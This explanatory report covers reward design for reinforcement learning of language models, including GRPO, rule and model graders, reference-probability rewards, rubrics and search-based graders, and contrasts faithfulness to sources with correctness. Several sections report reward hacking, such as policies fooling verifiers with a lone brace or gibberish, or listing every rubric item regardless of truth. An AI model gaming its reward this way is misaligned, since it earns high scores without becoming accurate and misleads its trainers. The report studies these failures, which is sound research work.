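# Reward models for open-ended answers, and the difference between faithfulness to sources and correctness

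## How reward models train language models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model. Developers of large language models use the scores in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model produces answers, receives a score for each one, and becomes more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored higher. A short program can score a sum or a piece of software, but no such program exists for a question like "Why did the bridge collapse?", so another language model grades the answer, often using documents from a search. An answer can agree with those documents, which researchers call faithfulness, and still get the facts wrong.

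### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy writes an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and one is drawn at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers. A grader then gives each answer a number, called the reward. Training adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens in high-reward answers more likely.

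A reward has to be compared with the reward expected for that question, since 0.7 is high for a hard question and low for an easy one. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older method, trains a second network about the size of the policy to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network's prediction with the average reward of several answers sampled for the same question, reducing the computation needed.

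Take four answers with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5, and these differences, the advantages, set the direction and strength of the update: two answers go up and two go down. The original formula also divides by the standard deviation of the group,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

which here turns the advantages into +1 and −1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) leaves the division out. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, the mean rises to 0.75, so each good answer gets only +0.25 while the bad one gets −0.75. Being right counts for less when the policy is usually right anyway. And if all four answers get the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, normalise their scores in a similar way and treat a batch of identical scores as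 a sign that the questions are too hard or too easy for the policy.

Real groups are larger than four answers. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training steps of 32 questions with 16 answers each, or 512 graded answers per step. The version called R1-Zero ran for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers, too many for people to grade directly.

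Two brakes keep the updates from running away. The first is a clip on how much credit any one token can earn. With the limit at 20%, say, once a token from a good answer has become 1.2 times as likely as it was when the policy wrote it, the objective gives nothing more for raising it further. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy as it stood at the start. For each token the penalty is

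$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1,$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the token's probability under the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ its probability under the reference model. When the two agree, this is zero. A token that the policy has made twice as likely costs 0.19, and one that it has made ten times as likely costs 1.40, all multiplied by a small coefficient (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*).

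How strong this penalty should be seems to depend on the grader. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that a weak penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics. Su and colleagues, who grade with a language model, keep the penalty to counter bias in that model. This makes sense because drifting far from the starting point is less of a worry when the reward comes from an answer key.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) still uses GRPO, but only to train specialist models, whose abilities DeepSeek then merges into a single model by another method.

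### Rewards from a rule

A verifiable reward is one that a fixed rule computes. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training with such rewards. Its method replaces the reward model with a function that returns a set reward if the answer passes the check and zero if it doesn't.

In mathematics, the policy has to put its final answer in a marked place, such as a box, where a program can find it. If the problem is 17 × 24, a box containing 408 earns the reward regardless of the working above it. For code, the rule is a unit test, a small program that runs the policy's code on a known input and compares the output with the right one. If the task is to sort a list, the test might input 3, 1, 2 and check that the output is 1, 2, 3.

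DeepSeek trained R1-Zero using only simple rules like these and a reward for keeping to the required format, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 competition mathematics exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of that run because it had seen policies raise their scores from such models without getting better at the task, a failure known as reward hacking.

Now try the bridge. In March 2024 a containership brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. The US agency that investigates transport accidents, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), blamed a single loose wire. It caused a blackout on the ship, which veered into the bridge and killed six highway workers, according to the NTSB's *Loose Wire on Containership Dali Leads to Blackouts* (2025). Suppose the policy answers the question like this:

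1. The Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore collapsed on March 26, 2024.
2. The containership Dali had struck a pier that held up the central span.
3. The ship had lost electrical power before the impact.
4. Investigators traced the blackout to a fire in the engine room.
5. Six highway workers died.

Four of the five sentences are true. The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) confirms the date and place, and the shipping news site gCaptain confirms the pier. The fourth sentence is false. The NTSB attributes the blackout to a badly connected signal wire.

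The simplest rule-based grader that Su and colleagues tried checks whether the response contains the reference answer. If the reference answer is "loose wire", the paragraph scores 0 because it doesn't contain that phrase. It would also score 0 if it gave an earthquake as the cause. If the fourth sentence were changed to "Investigators ruled out a loose wire", the paragraph would score 1, although that sentence would still be false.

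A softer rule, Jaccard similarity, doesn't solve the problem. It divides the number of words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Suppose the reference answer is "A loose wire caused a blackout on the ship, which struck the bridge." The false answer "A loose wire caused a fire on the ship, which struck the bridge" shares 10 of 12 words and scores 0.83. The true answer "The vessel lost power and hit a pier" shares 2 of 17 and scores 0.12. When Su and colleagues used this similarity as the reward on school mathematics questions with wordy reference answers, the policy finished at 41.7% accuracy, slightly below the 43.4% it had before training. With the crude rule it reached 57.2%, but they also found that only 60.3% of the mathematics questions have the single-number answers that rules handle well.

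### Rewards from a model

What the bridge paragraph needs is a grader that can read. There are two ways to build one from a language model.

A scalar reward model replaces the part of the network that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number. Its training data usually consists of pairs of answers to the same question with a note of which one is better, and training widens the gap between the two scores. In the standard formula (the Bradley-Terry model) the chance that answer A beats answer B is

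$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}},$$

so scores of 2 and 1 mean a 73% chance that A is the better answer. Only the gap matters. A score of 2 has no meaning on its own, and it comes with no reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* used a model of this type to grade helpfulness, with 66,000 pairs that another language model had judged four times each, in shuffled order. Even then DeepSeek brought preference rewards in only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

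A generative reward model keeps the network as it is and writes its verdict as text. For example, it might write that the fourth sentence wrongly gives the cause as a fire instead of a loose wire, and that the answer deserves 6 out of 10. A program then extracts the 6. Su and colleagues use a simpler version, in which the grader is given the reference answer and writes only 1 or 0. The reward depends on that token's probability. A 1 with probability 0.9 gives a reward of 0.9, and a 0 with probability 0.8 gives a reward of 0.2.

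In their survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) favour generative reward models because readers can inspect their reasons, they keep doing the task their original training prepared them for, and they handle unfamiliar material better. DeepSeek has also moved towards them. *DeepSeek-V3.2* grades general tasks with a generative reward model and a separate list of criteria for each prompt, and *DeepSeek-V4* drops scalar reward models and uses the policy itself as the grader.

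It is still unclear which kind grades better. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long answers, finds scalar models among the strongest overall, but generative models do better on mathematical reasoning, where most scalar models get only around 70% right. Written reasoning also takes more computation, since a few hundred extra words per verdict add up over millions of answers. To reduce this, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) proposes a single model that can switch between a quick score and a reasoned one.

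### One score or one per sentence

An outcome-supervised reward model learns from one score for the whole answer, while a process-supervised reward model learns from a score for each step, or for each sentence in prose. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) note in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that, in mathematics, both kinds of training show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only process supervision shows where the mistake is.

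The difference matters because GRPO, in its usual form, gives every token of an answer the same advantage, whatever that token contributed, as *FIPO* (2026) points out. Suppose the policy writes four answers about the bridge, each five sentences long, with four, three, three and two true sentences. If the outcome score is the share of true sentences, the scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4, and the mean is 0.6. The answer above, which has four true sentences, earns an advantage of +0.2. Its false sentence about the engine-room fire gets the same +0.2, so training makes that sentence more likely.

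*DeepSeekMath* also gives a version of GRPO for process rewards. It compares each sentence's score with the average over all sentences in the group, then gives each token the total for its own sentence and all later ones. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation, a true sentence is worth 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 and a false one 0 − 0.6 = −0.6:

| Sentence | True? | Advantage, one score for the answer | Advantage, one score per sentence |
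|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Date and place | yes | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| 2. Ship hits pier | yes | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3. Loss of power | yes | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 4. Engine-room fire | no | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 5. Six deaths | yes | +0.2 | +0.4 |

Training now makes only the false sentence less likely. The running total of rewards is a little odd for this kind of text, though. An early step in a derivation deserves some credit for what it leads to, but the date of the collapse did not help make the death toll correct.

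An all-or-nothing outcome score errs in the other direction. If one sentence in a five-sentence answer is false, the whole answer scores 0, and if any other answer in the group scored 1, training makes the four true sentences less likely along with the false one. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, and they label answers sentence by sentence to avoid penalising the parts that were right.

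The best-known evidence for process supervision comes from mathematics. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI trained one reward model with process supervision and another with outcome supervision, then used each to pick the best of many attempted solutions to each problem. On a set of recent science and mathematics exam questions, with 100 attempts per question, the process-supervised model picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the outcome-supervised model 63.8%. Taking the most common answer was correct 61.3% of the time. The two models had different training data, which makes the comparison less clear, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. The process-supervised model required about 800,000 human labels on individual steps.

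It is less clear how much of this applies to factual prose. Lightman and colleagues score a solution by multiplying together the probabilities that each step is correct. By this method, the bridge answer would score 0.08 if its four true sentences got 0.95 each and the false one got 0.1. Such a low score is fair for a proof, which one wrong step invalidates, but it seems harsh for a paragraph that gets four facts out of five right. *VeriGate* (2026) also notes that an outcome reward from a sound rule is sparse but hard to exploit, whereas step scores come from a learned model that can be biased or badly calibrated. This difference in reliability is smaller for open questions, because the outcome score comes from a learned model too.

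The two kinds of supervision have also started to overlap. A generative grader can check an answer step by step in its own reasoning before it gives a single verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to strengthen this step-by-step checking by rewarding the grader only for a correct final verdict.

To mark the fourth sentence false, any of these graders needs information about the real cause of the blackout, either from its weights or from text in its input. Retrieval supplies that text by searching the web or a fixed collection for relevant documents, which software then adds to the model's input. The policy can receive the documents before it answers, and the grader can receive them with the answer, as the grader of Ma and colleagues does.

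## Grading an open answer without a rule

The rules researchers use are more careful than a search for the phrase "loose wire", and some can tell that two differently written formulas are equal, but they still reject many right answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based checkers on a question set that spans fields such as physics and finance. The checkers accepted only 35%, 58% and 47% of the right answers, though at least 98% of the answers they accepted were right. "Right" here means that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged the answer to match the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 answers from this and other sets, and they almost always agreed with GPT-4o.

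A rule can reject a correct answer written in a different form from the reference, such as 45° for π/4 or "180 minutes" for "3 hours". On four mathematics sets the same checkers did better, accepting between 78% and 95% of correct answers. But they missed more correct answers from stronger models, apparently because those models solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to match.

Marking a correct answer wrong is harmful under GRPO. If all four answers in a group are right but the rule matches only two, training makes the other two less likely because of how they are worded.

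The natural fix is to have a language model recheck answers that the rule rejects. Huang and colleagues did this with an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters, and the policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% using the rule alone. For the broader question set, they used a verifier that other researchers had trained for the task. Training on that set raised the policy's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 36.4% to 45.0%, compared with 41.4% using the rule alone.

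Huang and colleagues also tried to improve the small verifier model by fine-tuning it on its verdicts that agreed with GPT-4o's. In a static test on mathematics, it then caught 62% of the right answers that the rule had missed, up from 49%. But it failed as a reward in training. GPT-4o graded the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint, and on the broad question set the verifier's reward diverged from GPT-4o's after about 200 steps, with the gap reaching about 0.2. The policy finished at 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below where it had started. In the mathematics runs, the two rewards diverged after 400 to 450 steps. Most of the exploits that the verifier marked as correct were either a single character, such as an opening brace, or a long run of gibberish.

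A grader can become more accurate on a static test and still make a worse reward, because the test contains the sort of answers that models normally write, while a policy in training drifts towards answers that the grader wrongly accepts.

Huang and colleagues tried thirteen such tricks on a range of verifiers. One small model tuned for mathematics accepted 44% of answers made of empty symbols. Verifiers that write out their reasoning did worst, probably because a misleading answer can influence the reasoning before the verdict. xVerify, which outputs only a verdict, accepted about 1% or less of the trick answers in the main categories, and when it was used as the reward, its scores stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This is evidence against having a small grader write out its reasoning. A general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters also accepted few trick answers, 1.2% on average.

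A training run without reward hacking does not prove that the grader is robust. The off-the-shelf 1.5-billion-parameter grader accepted 24% of the empty-symbol answers in the probe, but the policy never exploited this flaw in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their 7-billion-parameter policy was too weak to discover it.

### Comparing the answer with a reference answer

All of these graders had a reference answer, so they only had to decide whether two texts meant the same thing. Su and colleagues base their whole method on how easily a large language model can do this. They also had good reason to look beyond rules, because 60.3% of the questions in their mathematics data had a single-number answer, but only 45.4% of exam questions across many subjects did.

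They trained their 7-billion-parameter grader to predict the verdicts of a 72-billion-parameter one. First, they trained a policy on 40,000 exam questions with the large model as grader, and kept all four answers that the policy wrote to each question. This gave them 160,000 answers, each with a verdict of 1 or 0, on which they fine-tuned the small model. The process required no hand labeling. Because the answers came from a policy in the middle of training, they included the messy formatting that a grader has to handle.

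The small grader receives the question, the reference answer and the last line of the policy's answer, where the policy is supposed to state its conclusion. It replies with only a 1 or a 0, as described earlier, and in the 2026 version of the method the reward is

$$r = \frac{p(1)}{p(0) + p(1)},$$

where $p(1)$ and $p(0)$ are the probabilities of the two verdicts. If the grader gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.2, with the rest on stray tokens, the reward is 0.75.

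On 6,000 test questions from college exams, the policy got 15.0% right before training. With the simplest training algorithm that Su and colleagues tried, the results were:

| Source of the reward | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| Rule | 24.2% |
| Small grader, verdict of 1 or 0 | 27.3% |
| Small grader, probability of the verdict | 31.2% |
| Large grader, probability of the verdict | 30.3% |
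| Off-the-shelf model of the small grader's size, probability of the verdict | 10.9% |

The last row shows a risk of using small off-the-shelf models as graders. Su and colleagues explain that these models often give right answers too low a probability, even when their yes-or-no verdict would have been correct. More data widened the gap between the small trained grader and the rule. As the training set grew from 20,000 to 100,000 questions, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0% with the trained grader and fell from 26.2% to 16.9% with the rule. A rule that repeatedly marks right answers wrong because of their wording would have about that effect.

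These numbers may be inflated because the large grader also marked the test. If the small grader learned a bias from it, the policy could learn to satisfy that bias and score higher on the test as a result. The large grader agreed with people on 93% of 500 answers. The 7% disagreement is as large as the 7-point lead, but it could explain the lead only if the errors mostly favored the leading policy. On established benchmarks outside the training data, the lead over the rule was only 1.0 point in mathematics and 2.3 points in general reasoning.

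It is also unclear how well the method works on longer answers. The reference answers in the exam data average about four words. The grader receives only the last line, so it would judge the five-sentence answer about the Baltimore bridge by "Six highway workers died." A policy could write any number of false sentences and still earn full marks if it ended with "The cause was a loose wire."

What stands in for the truth here is the reference answer, and the grader has no way to tell if it is wrong. For the exam data this is a small worry, because subject experts wrote the answers. Su and colleagues also train on NaturalReasoning, a collection whose reference answers come from language models. One of the examples they print from it asks for the second derivative of $2x^3e^{4x}$. The right answer is $(12x + 48x^2 + 32x^3)e^{4x}$. The reference answer works out to $(6x^2 + 32x^3 + 32x^4)e^{4x}$,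 which is false, so a grader that did its job perfectly would reward the mistake and give the right answer nothing. (A grader may also disregard the reference answer and go by its own knowledge, which would help in this case and hurt in others.)

### The probability of the reference answer

A grader is one more model to train, run and protect from tricks. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do without one. The policy reasons and answers as usual. Software then cuts out the answer, pastes the reference answer in its place and reads off the probability that the policy gives to each token of it. The basic score is the average,

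$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y^*|} \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the policy's reasoning, $y^*$ the reference answer and $|y^*|$ its length in tokens. If the reasoning has narrowed the cause down to faulty wiring, the words "loose wire" become likely and the score goes up.

Some reference answers, such as "yes", are likely even without reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore compute the same average without the reasoning, subtract it from the average with the reasoning, and limit the result to between 0 and 1. If the reference answer averages 0.8 with the reasoning and 0.5 without it, the reward is 0.3.

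The reward averages the token probabilities because multiplying them gives one unlikely token too much weight. Suppose a reference answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. If the first probability rises to 0.05, the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55, while the length-adjusted product (here, the cube root of the product) rises from 0.18 to 0.32. Yet a probability of 0.01 may only mean that the policy assigns a higher probability to a synonym.

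Yu and colleagues used RLPR, a method that needs no grader, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 77,000 questions outside mathematics. The model's average over seven benchmarks rose from 40.9% to 53.6%. This was slightly higher than the same model's average after training with a rule as the grader (52.6%) or with a specially trained verifier (52.0%). With Llama 3.1 8B, the average was 42.3% for RLPR and 38.5% for the rule.

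The formula does not include the answer the policy wrote. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, note this about rewards of this family and consider it an advantage, since training no longer has to sample an answer. But it is a problem for factual questions. Suppose the policy reasons its way to the loose wire and then writes "an engine-room fire" as its answer. It earns the same reward as it would have for "a loose wire". RLPR applies the reward to the whole response, so if the reward is above average, training makes the false answer more likely along with the reasoning.

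A decent defence of using the reference answer's probability as the reward is that it reduces noise. Suppose that, after some reasoning, the policy has a 70% chance of writing exactly the reference answer. Checking each answer would give a reward of 1 seven times in ten and 0 otherwise, while a flat reward of 0.7 has the same average with less noise. Slips like the engine-room fire average out over many samples. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that this argument assumes that only one string of words is right and that the check requires an exact match. The argument also concerns the probability of the whole reference answer, which RLPR's average over tokens only roughly approximates.

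Open questions break the assumption because a correct answer can be worded in more than one way. "A badly connected signal wire" is as true as "a loose wire", but a policy that favours the longer phrase gives the shorter one a lower probability. *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (2026) brings the policy's written answer back into the reward, which is the expected probability of the reference answer given that written answer. A paraphrase should therefore score well, and a wrong answer such as the fire should not.

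Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, keep RLPR's score and add a bonus for departing from the reference answer a little. They had a language model reword reference answers and checked 2,000 of the rewordings by hand. Policies trained with RLPR gave the rewordings a lower probability than policies trained with DARL did, which suggests that RLPR teaches the reference answer's wording along with its content. With $r(y^*)$ for the average probability of the reference answer and $r(y)$ for that of the policy's own answer, DARL's reward is

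$$\bar r = \alpha\, r(y^*) + \beta\,\Delta r \;\text{ if }\; \Delta r \le \frac{r(y^*)}{\gamma}, \qquad \bar r = \alpha\, r(y^*) \;\text{ otherwise},$$

where $\Delta r = \max(r(y^*) - r(y),\, 0)$. The default settings are $\alpha = 0.99$, $\beta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 10$. If the reference answer averages 0.60, the policy's own answer earns a bonus when its average lies between 0.54 and 0.60. At 0.55 the bonus is 0.0005, and at 0.50 there is none.

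The idea is that two answers probably mean the same thing if they are about equally likely after the same reasoning. That seems unreliable for facts, because if the reasoning leaves the cause of the blackout open, "a loose wire" and "an engine-room fire" could easily be about equally likely.

DARL's reported gain over RLPR averages 9.5 points across seven tests of logic, coding and writing, but the bonus explains only part of it. On a set of English logic puzzles, RLPR scored 31.9%, DARL without the bonus scored 42.4%, and full DARL scored 43.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from something else in the training. On a writing test, RLPR and DARL without the bonus both scored 67.5 and full DARL scored 70.9, so the whole gain came from the bonus. This fits the idea that the bonus helps where many different answers are acceptable.

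The probability of a reference answer falls as the answer gets longer. If every token of a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that training on such a reward makes no progress. Only rewards based on the logarithm of the probability worked in every setting they tried. Even those did no better on long answers than ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers, and the policy's reasoning shrank to very little. Reinforcement learning with this family of rewards has therefore yet to be shown to improve on fine-tuning for the paragraph-length answers that matter here.

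### Ticking off a rubric

For many questions no single reference answer will do, yet someone who knows the subject can say what a good answer should contain. A rubric sets this down as a list of criteria, and a language model ticks off the ones that an answer meets. A rubric for the bridge question might have three lines:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives a loose or badly connected wire as the cause of the blackout | 3 |
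| States that the ship lost power before it hit the bridge | 2 |
| States that the ship struck a pier | 1 |

The answer that blames an engine-room fire meets the second and third criteria and earns 3 points out of 6, or a reward of 0.5. Correcting the cause raises the reward to 1. An answer can meet the criteria in any wording, and the grader checks each of the three separately instead of judging the whole answer at once. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses lists of criteria for general tasks in the same way.

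The first line of this rubric tests correctness because its author wrote the fact into it. If the line read "Gives the cause of the blackout" instead, the grader would have to work out the cause itself and might well accept an answer that blames the fire. A criterion like "Is factually accurate" is worse still, since it leaves the grader with the original problem of deciding whether the answer is accurate.

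Even a well-informed rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the answer included an invented claim that ice had cracked the pier the winter before, its score would stay at 0.5 because no line of the rubric mentions ice. The author could deduct points for false statements, but would have to foresee them or again rely on the grader's knowledge. A policy in training can also learn to mention everything a rubric might ask for, true or not, which is a form of reward hacking.

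### Searching before choosing

A grader that lacks a fact could also look it up. *OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a grader that does this, called OpenRM. It receives a question and two long answers and picks the better one. This is a simpler task than checking an answer claim by claim against retrieved text, as some other graders do.

OpenRM starts by writing out its reasoning. It can then write a search query, marked for either Wikipedia or arXiv, the repository of scientific papers. Software runs the search and adds the results to OpenRM's input. OpenRM can then reason further, search again or finish with a letter, and its instructions are to stop after two attempts that find nothing useful.

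Hu and colleagues trained OpenRM itself by reinforcement learning, with GRPO and groups of five attempts per question. The reward for an attempt is

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.5\,\text{sign}(R_{\text{verdict}})\,R_{\text{tool}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the letter matches the label and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{tool}}$ is 1 for a suitable choice of search tool. Since the sign of 0 is 0, the total reward is 0 when the verdict is wrong, however good the search was. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1, or 1.5 with the right tool.

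Both parts of this design matter. When Hu and colleagues removed the reward term for tool use, OpenRM stopped searching and guessed. When they rewarded tool use regardless of the verdict, it searched far too much, which is reward hacking by the grader itself.

To create the labels, Hu and colleagues took documents from sources such as Wikipedia and scientific papers and had a language model write a question from each one. The same model then answered the question twice, once with the document in its input and once without. They labelled the answer written with the document as preferred and the other as rejected. This gave them more than 27,000 training pairs with no human labelling, plus 2,000 for testing.

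The label therefore records which answer the model wrote with access to a source, and nobody checked which answer was true. The answer written with the source will often be the true one, since a model that can read the relevant article makes fewer things up. But if the source is an early news report that wrongly blames a fire for the Dali's blackout, the answer that repeats this mistake is preferred, even if the other answer correctly identifies a loose wire as the cause.

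On its own test pairs, OpenRM chose the labelled answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 62.8% for GPT-4o with search tools and 63.2% for Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the test labels were made the same way as the training labels. OpenRM had trained on 27,000 examples of the difference between an answer written with a document and one written without, and the other two on none. Some of that difference shows in the text, since a rival grader with no search tools rose from 54.2% to 68.0% after training on the same pairs. In a pair that Hu and colleagues print in full, one answer opens by stating that the provided information doesn't cover the topic and that what follows comes from the model's own knowledge, so a grader could reject it without checking any facts.

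DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the labelled answer in only 33% of the medical pairs, and in 34% when it could search. Random choice would give 50%, so the model seems to have preferred the answer written without the document about two-thirds of the time. Either fluent guesswork misled it, or the answers written without the document were often better. Which explanation is right can't be determined from the published numbers, but the second would cast doubt on the labels.

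Tests with other labels are a fairer measure. OpenRM averaged 78.5% on two established benchmarks for reward models, about the same as the 78.1% of a rival trained on about fifteen times as much data. Three volunteers rated the factual soundness of its choices on a sample of cases at 2.83 out of 3, compared with 1.73 for a grader without search. Hu and colleagues also used OpenRM to pick training data for a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average on three question-answering benchmarks rose from 45.9% to 48.0%, compared with 47.1% when the grader without search picked the data. So the labels do seem to carry some information about truth, though the benefit to the policy is small so far.

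It is also hard to know how much OpenRM's searches contribute to a given verdict. In one published example, for a question about foreign influences on Romanian culture, its search returned text about Slavic influences, while the main example in answer A was a soup of supposedly Ottoman origin. OpenRM still chose A, on the grounds that it was more detailed and specific.

| Method | What stands in for the truth | Characteristic error |
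|---|---|---|
| Rule | A reference answer, matched by its form | Rejects right answers in unexpected wording |
| Model that compares with a reference answer | A reference answer, matched by its meaning | Rewards any mistake in the reference answer; can accept gibberish |
| Probability of the reference answer | The reference answer's exact wording | Ignores the answer that the policy wrote |
| Rubric | The facts that its author wrote into the criteria | Misses false statements that no criterion covers |
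| Search before choosing (OpenRM) | Which answer had access to a document | Can prefer an answer that repeats the document's mistakes |

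## What faithfulness and correctness mean

OpenRM's training labels are reliable only when the answers that agree with a document are also the correct ones. Ma and colleagues define faithfulness as the extent to which an answer aligns with the supporting documents, and correctness as the objective accuracy of a sentence.

Faithfulness is a function $F(s, D)$ of a sentence $s$ and a set of documents $D$, while correctness is a function $C(s, w)$ of the sentence and the world $w$. Changing the documents can therefore change whether a sentence is faithful, but not whether it is true (unless the sentence is about the documents). For example, "A loose wire caused the Dali's blackout" is true, and it is faithful to the NTSB's report but not to a 2020 guidebook to Baltimore.

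"Aligns with" is still vague, because documents can support a sentence, contradict it or not mention its subject at all. Suppose the only document is a short notice that a loose wire caused the blackout. It supports the sentence about the wire, contradicts the one about an engine-room fire, and doesn't mention whether ice had cracked the pier. Only the sentence about the wire is faithful under a strict definition, while a loose definition accepts anything the documents don't contradict, including the invented claim about ice. This report uses the strict definition unless a source it discusses uses another.

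A sentence also needs its context. "It had lost power before the impact" is neither true nor false until the reader knows what "it" is. For this reason, *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) first formally defines when a stand-alone statement is attributable to a source, then extends the definition to statements in context.

### From summaries to answers

The distinction developed in research on automatic summaries, where each summary has one source document. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by machines and one by a journalist. Three trained annotators marked every part of a summary that the article didn't support, called a hallucination. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article, and an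 extrinsic one adds information that isn't in it.

The best system's summaries were free of hallucinations 26.9% of the time, compared with 23.1% for the journalists' summaries. The journalists presumably hadn't made anything up. The BBC uses their summaries to introduce its articles, so they often contain true details that the rest of the article doesn't repeat. A grader that scored only faithfulness would have ranked the system above the journalists.

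Maynez and colleagues also measured factuality, their word for correctness. Annotators checked the hallucinated machine summaries against the article and outside sources such as Wikipedia, and found that 7.8% of the best system's summaries were unfaithful but true. But over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were false, so a grader that penalized every unsupported addition would rarely have penalized a true one.

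A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found a different balance in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*. They checked 2,838 names, dates and other such items in 800 summaries by a model called BART. Of these items, 15.5% were true additions and 14.8% were false ones, so about half the additions were true. In one summary, "Mr Juncker" became "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is right and helpful although the article gave neither his title nor his first name. This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which judged whole summaries, so that a summary with one true and one false addition counted as false. But Cao and colleagues were also strict, counting an item as false if they could find nothing online to settle it. They also built a reward that penalises only the additions a classifier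 judges to be false, an early case of training for correctness instead of faithfulness.

Maynez and colleagues' annotation scheme did not allow for errors in the source article. They didn't check whether faithful summaries were true, and they told annotators to count any summary that contradicted its article as not factual. This is reasonable for BBC news articles but less so for web search results.

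Other researchers treat the source itself as the fact, which makes factuality and faithfulness indistinguishable, as *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) points out. The survey keeps the two apart, as does *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), which describes factuality as "absolute correctness". But Cossio's definition of an extrinsic hallucination differs from the 2020 one. It requires inconsistency with the training data or reality, so Juncker's title, which is extrinsic by the 2020 definition, probably wouldn't count.

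Work on question answering added the requirement that an answer give users what they wanted. Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, call a response correct if it accurately satisfies the user's information need. A true but irrelevant sentence therefore fails, but when a response does answer the question, they judge only that part for correctness. If a model names Ottawa as Canada's capital and adds the city's population, they check the capital for correctness but the population only for faithfulness, because checking extra facts for truth is hard "without an oracle". Faithfulness is often used as a substitute when correctness is too hard to check.

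In the paper's own example, a user asks where the band One Direction are from. GPT-3.5 answers London, which the passage supports, and Mullingar, which it doesn't. Both answers are correct, so faithfulness to the passage and correctness can't always stand in for each other.

Adlakha and colleagues found a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness. On questions that people had typed into Google, Llama-2's responses contained 59.3% of the words in the reference answers, and those of Flan-T5, an older model, contained 54.0%. But when both models had the right passage, only 69.4% of Llama-2's words came from it, compared with 94.0% of Flan-T5's. The trade-off isn't inevitable, since Flan-T5 did better on both measures on questions that require two passages. Counting shared words also lowers a chatty model's score for phrasing alone.

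### The four combinations

Since a sentence can be faithful or not and correct or not, there are four possible combinations. Ma and colleagues print a case of each, translated from Chinese:

| Question | What the answer claims | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the highest alcohol content of vodka? | 96%, in a Polish rectified spirit | yes | yes |
| What does a seller owe for refusing to deliver goods? | Three to ten times the price, under the E-Commerce Law | yes | no |
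| How many calories are in 100 g of ham sausage? | About 212 kcal | no | yes |
| Why teach students to sketch a cube? | It teaches them to combine square and round forms | no | no |

The vodka and penalty answers both repeat their sources, but the penalty answer's source is wrong. The annotator noted on the penalty answer that compensation should follow the contract or the actual loss. A grader that only compared answers with the documents would give this bad legal advice full marks, so the penalty answer best justifies a separate check for correctness.

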